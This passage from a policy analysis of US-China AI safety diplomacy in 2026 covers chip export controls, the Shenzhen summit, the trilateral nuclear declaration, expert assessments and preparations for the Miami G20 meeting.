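Bessent, China's main counterpart on AI safety, treats the subjects as separate, at least in practice. In September, Bessent and He Lifeng kept chip controls out of their AI session, and in November Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he defended the remote-access rule, the newest restriction on China's AI industry. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Bessent's own department wrote and directed it with the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026).

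Bessent's position is convincing for the existing commitments, because neither government needs advanced chips to answer an incident warning or to keep a president in charge of nuclear weapons. His position would be harder to defend if the two sides began discussing limits on autonomous weapons or on training large models. China would then be accepting restraint in a field where the United States was also holding it back, and it would probably ask for chips in return.

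The controls might also make such limits harder to check. If China switches to its own chips, American inspectors trying to count them would have to rely on Chinese sales records. The new rule may help a little in the meantime, because it requires exporters to obtain records on who uses a foreign data centre.

### Whether AI talks have bought anything else

Neither government is known to have made a concession on trade, chips or Taiwan in exchange for the AI talks. The clearest evidence is what each side asks for. Before Shenzhen, Washington wanted China to buy more farm goods, ease its curbs on rare earths and release two detained Americans, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*, former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler described the threat of higher tariffs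 as leverage to secure minerals and farm purchases. AI safety isn't among these demands, perhaps because AI commitments require so little of either side that neither would have to offer a concession to get them.

The timing also makes it less likely that Washington traded chips for talks. Trump approved H200 sales five months before the two governments agreed on the new dialogue, and Washington tightened its chip rules just after the dialogue began.

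China might still gain indirectly. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, thinks Xi's aim in the summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dialogue on AI suits that aim because it can continue for years without results. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington takes a tougher line. Beijing could treat the incident channel the same way, though neither Shen nor anyone in Beijing has said it will.

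Linkage can also support an agreement. In the game with T = 15, a pledge on autonomous weapons held only if each side had a 67 per cent chance of catching the other. If breaking the pledge also ended a trade truce worth another 2 per year to each government, the cheater would lose 4 a year instead of 2, and a 33 per cent chance of detection would be enough. But Washington would have to be willing to restart a trade war, at great cost to itself, over a violation it might not be able to prove. A false alarm would also destroy both agreements.

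### Whether a quarrel would end the talks

Chip disputes didn't stop the AI talks in 2026. On 4 June, weeks after the Beijing summit, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In July, Beijing condemned new US tariffs and rejected allegations that Chinese companies had trained their AI models on American systems, but held off retaliating (Xu, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*, 2026). The AI Dialogue still opened in September. After the November rule, Xi met Trump and again called for cooperation on AI safety, and officials on both sides kept preparing for another round of AI talks.

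On 25 November Washington proposed the 20 per cent tariff, which was within the limits of the truce. The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* notes that China's Foreign Ministry rejected the American accusations without threatening to retaliate. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) explains that the tariff can't take effect until after a public comment period, so Beijing could wait.

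These were fairly mild tests, since both governments wanted the next summit to go ahead. Failure to renew the truce in January would be a harder test, because the officials who run the AI talks would be at the centre of the dispute. The new Democratic majorities in Congress could also cause trouble, since they are likely to press for stricter controls on advanced chips. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, that Beijing sensed "a storm coming".

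Taiwan is probably a greater danger to dialogue than chips are. Beijing suspended military talks in 2022 and nuclear talks in 2024 because of Taiwan, but it hasn't broken off a dialogue over chips in the same way. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Global Times (2026), relaying the Chinese account, quotes Trump as answering that the United States doesn't support "Taiwan independence". Earlier presidents had said the same, so this was not a new concession, though Beijing valued hearing it from Trump.

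A dispute over Taiwan need not end talks between the US and China. In December 2025 Washington announced about $11 billion in arms sales to the island. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies and held large exercises nearby, but it still received Trump five months later. The AI Dialogue might survive another such sale because trade officials run it. It would be unlikely to survive a blockade or an attack, in which the two militaries would also use Maven and the PLA's drones against each other. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, so the dispute over the island would quickly merge with the one over chips.

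### Nuclear weapons at Shenzhen

After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump joined him and Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a four-point declaration. In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The other points concerned the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

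The sentence on nuclear war comes from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a three-way dialogue is more interesting, given Beijing's suspension of nuclear talks with Washington. But the leaders set no date and announced no negotiations on cuts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said at the start of the meeting that giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do". Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration didn't set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

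Washington wants China to join a successor to New START. China has always refused three-way talks on nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

The declaration doesn't mention AI or repeat the Lima pledge on human control. All three governments published it in nearly identical versions, with the leaders' names in a different order. Negotiators could therefore agree on a text that day, which makes it more significant that they never produced an agreed text of the understanding on AI in military decisions. A dialogue on nuclear risks would be a natural place to discuss AI in early warning, but none of the three governments has publicly proposed this.

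### What the summits achieved

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He reasoned that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away. Nothing published after Shenzhen contradicts him, since the only new AI commitment made there was oral.

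Other American judgements are harsher. Shane Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that the three-way declaration would fit on an index card, probably belonged in the trash, and named none of the wars being fought. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argued that China had gained room to manoeuvre on Taiwan and an easing of US technology restrictions, while the United States had gained nothing strategically. Her point about technology fits the H200 decision better than it fits the events of November, when Washington tightened its rules.

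In China, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University gave the most favourable assessment. He told the state-run Global Times that Trump's attitude showed the Republican defeat in the midterms had not changed his basic approach to China. Wu also said working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice, indirectly admitting that much remained undone. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, called trade the "anchor" of the relationship and wanted Washington to address the friction its chip rule had caused.

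Chinese scholars rarely criticise Xi's diplomacy in public, so they express their doubts more mildly. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings but warned against "excessive illusions", because it wouldn't change Washington's decision to compete with China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed judging the summits by whether they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. So far, the incident channel would fail that test.

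Rogers Pay, of the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, said the "low-hanging fruits have been harvested" in the trade talks, but he thought that simply holding relations steady was significant after the midterms and the scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned from the company over a relationship with a woman US intelligence suspects of spying for China, and returned to the job on 23 November with Trump's help. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought there was still low-hanging fruit in AI, in particular a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Both could be right, since trade negotiators have had a year of regular bargaining and the new AI Dialogue is only a few months old.

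### Preparations for Miami

The G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington saw the summit mainly as a setting for a Trump-Xi meeting (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). That meeting would be their fourth since May.

The claim that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami comes largely from Trump. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump told Fox News Xi would come and the two would meet there. On 4 December Trump told reporters that China would be represented but didn't say by whom, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). He doesn't expect Putin to attend, as Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* also reported,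 so another three-way summit is unlikely.

The truce will probably take up most of the meeting, because it expires less than four weeks later. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi's team would need to "negotiate night and day" beforehand with the friendlier members of Trump's administration to stop further chip controls. Shen expects little substantive progress in Miami and thinks stability would be enough. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the presidents to sign there.
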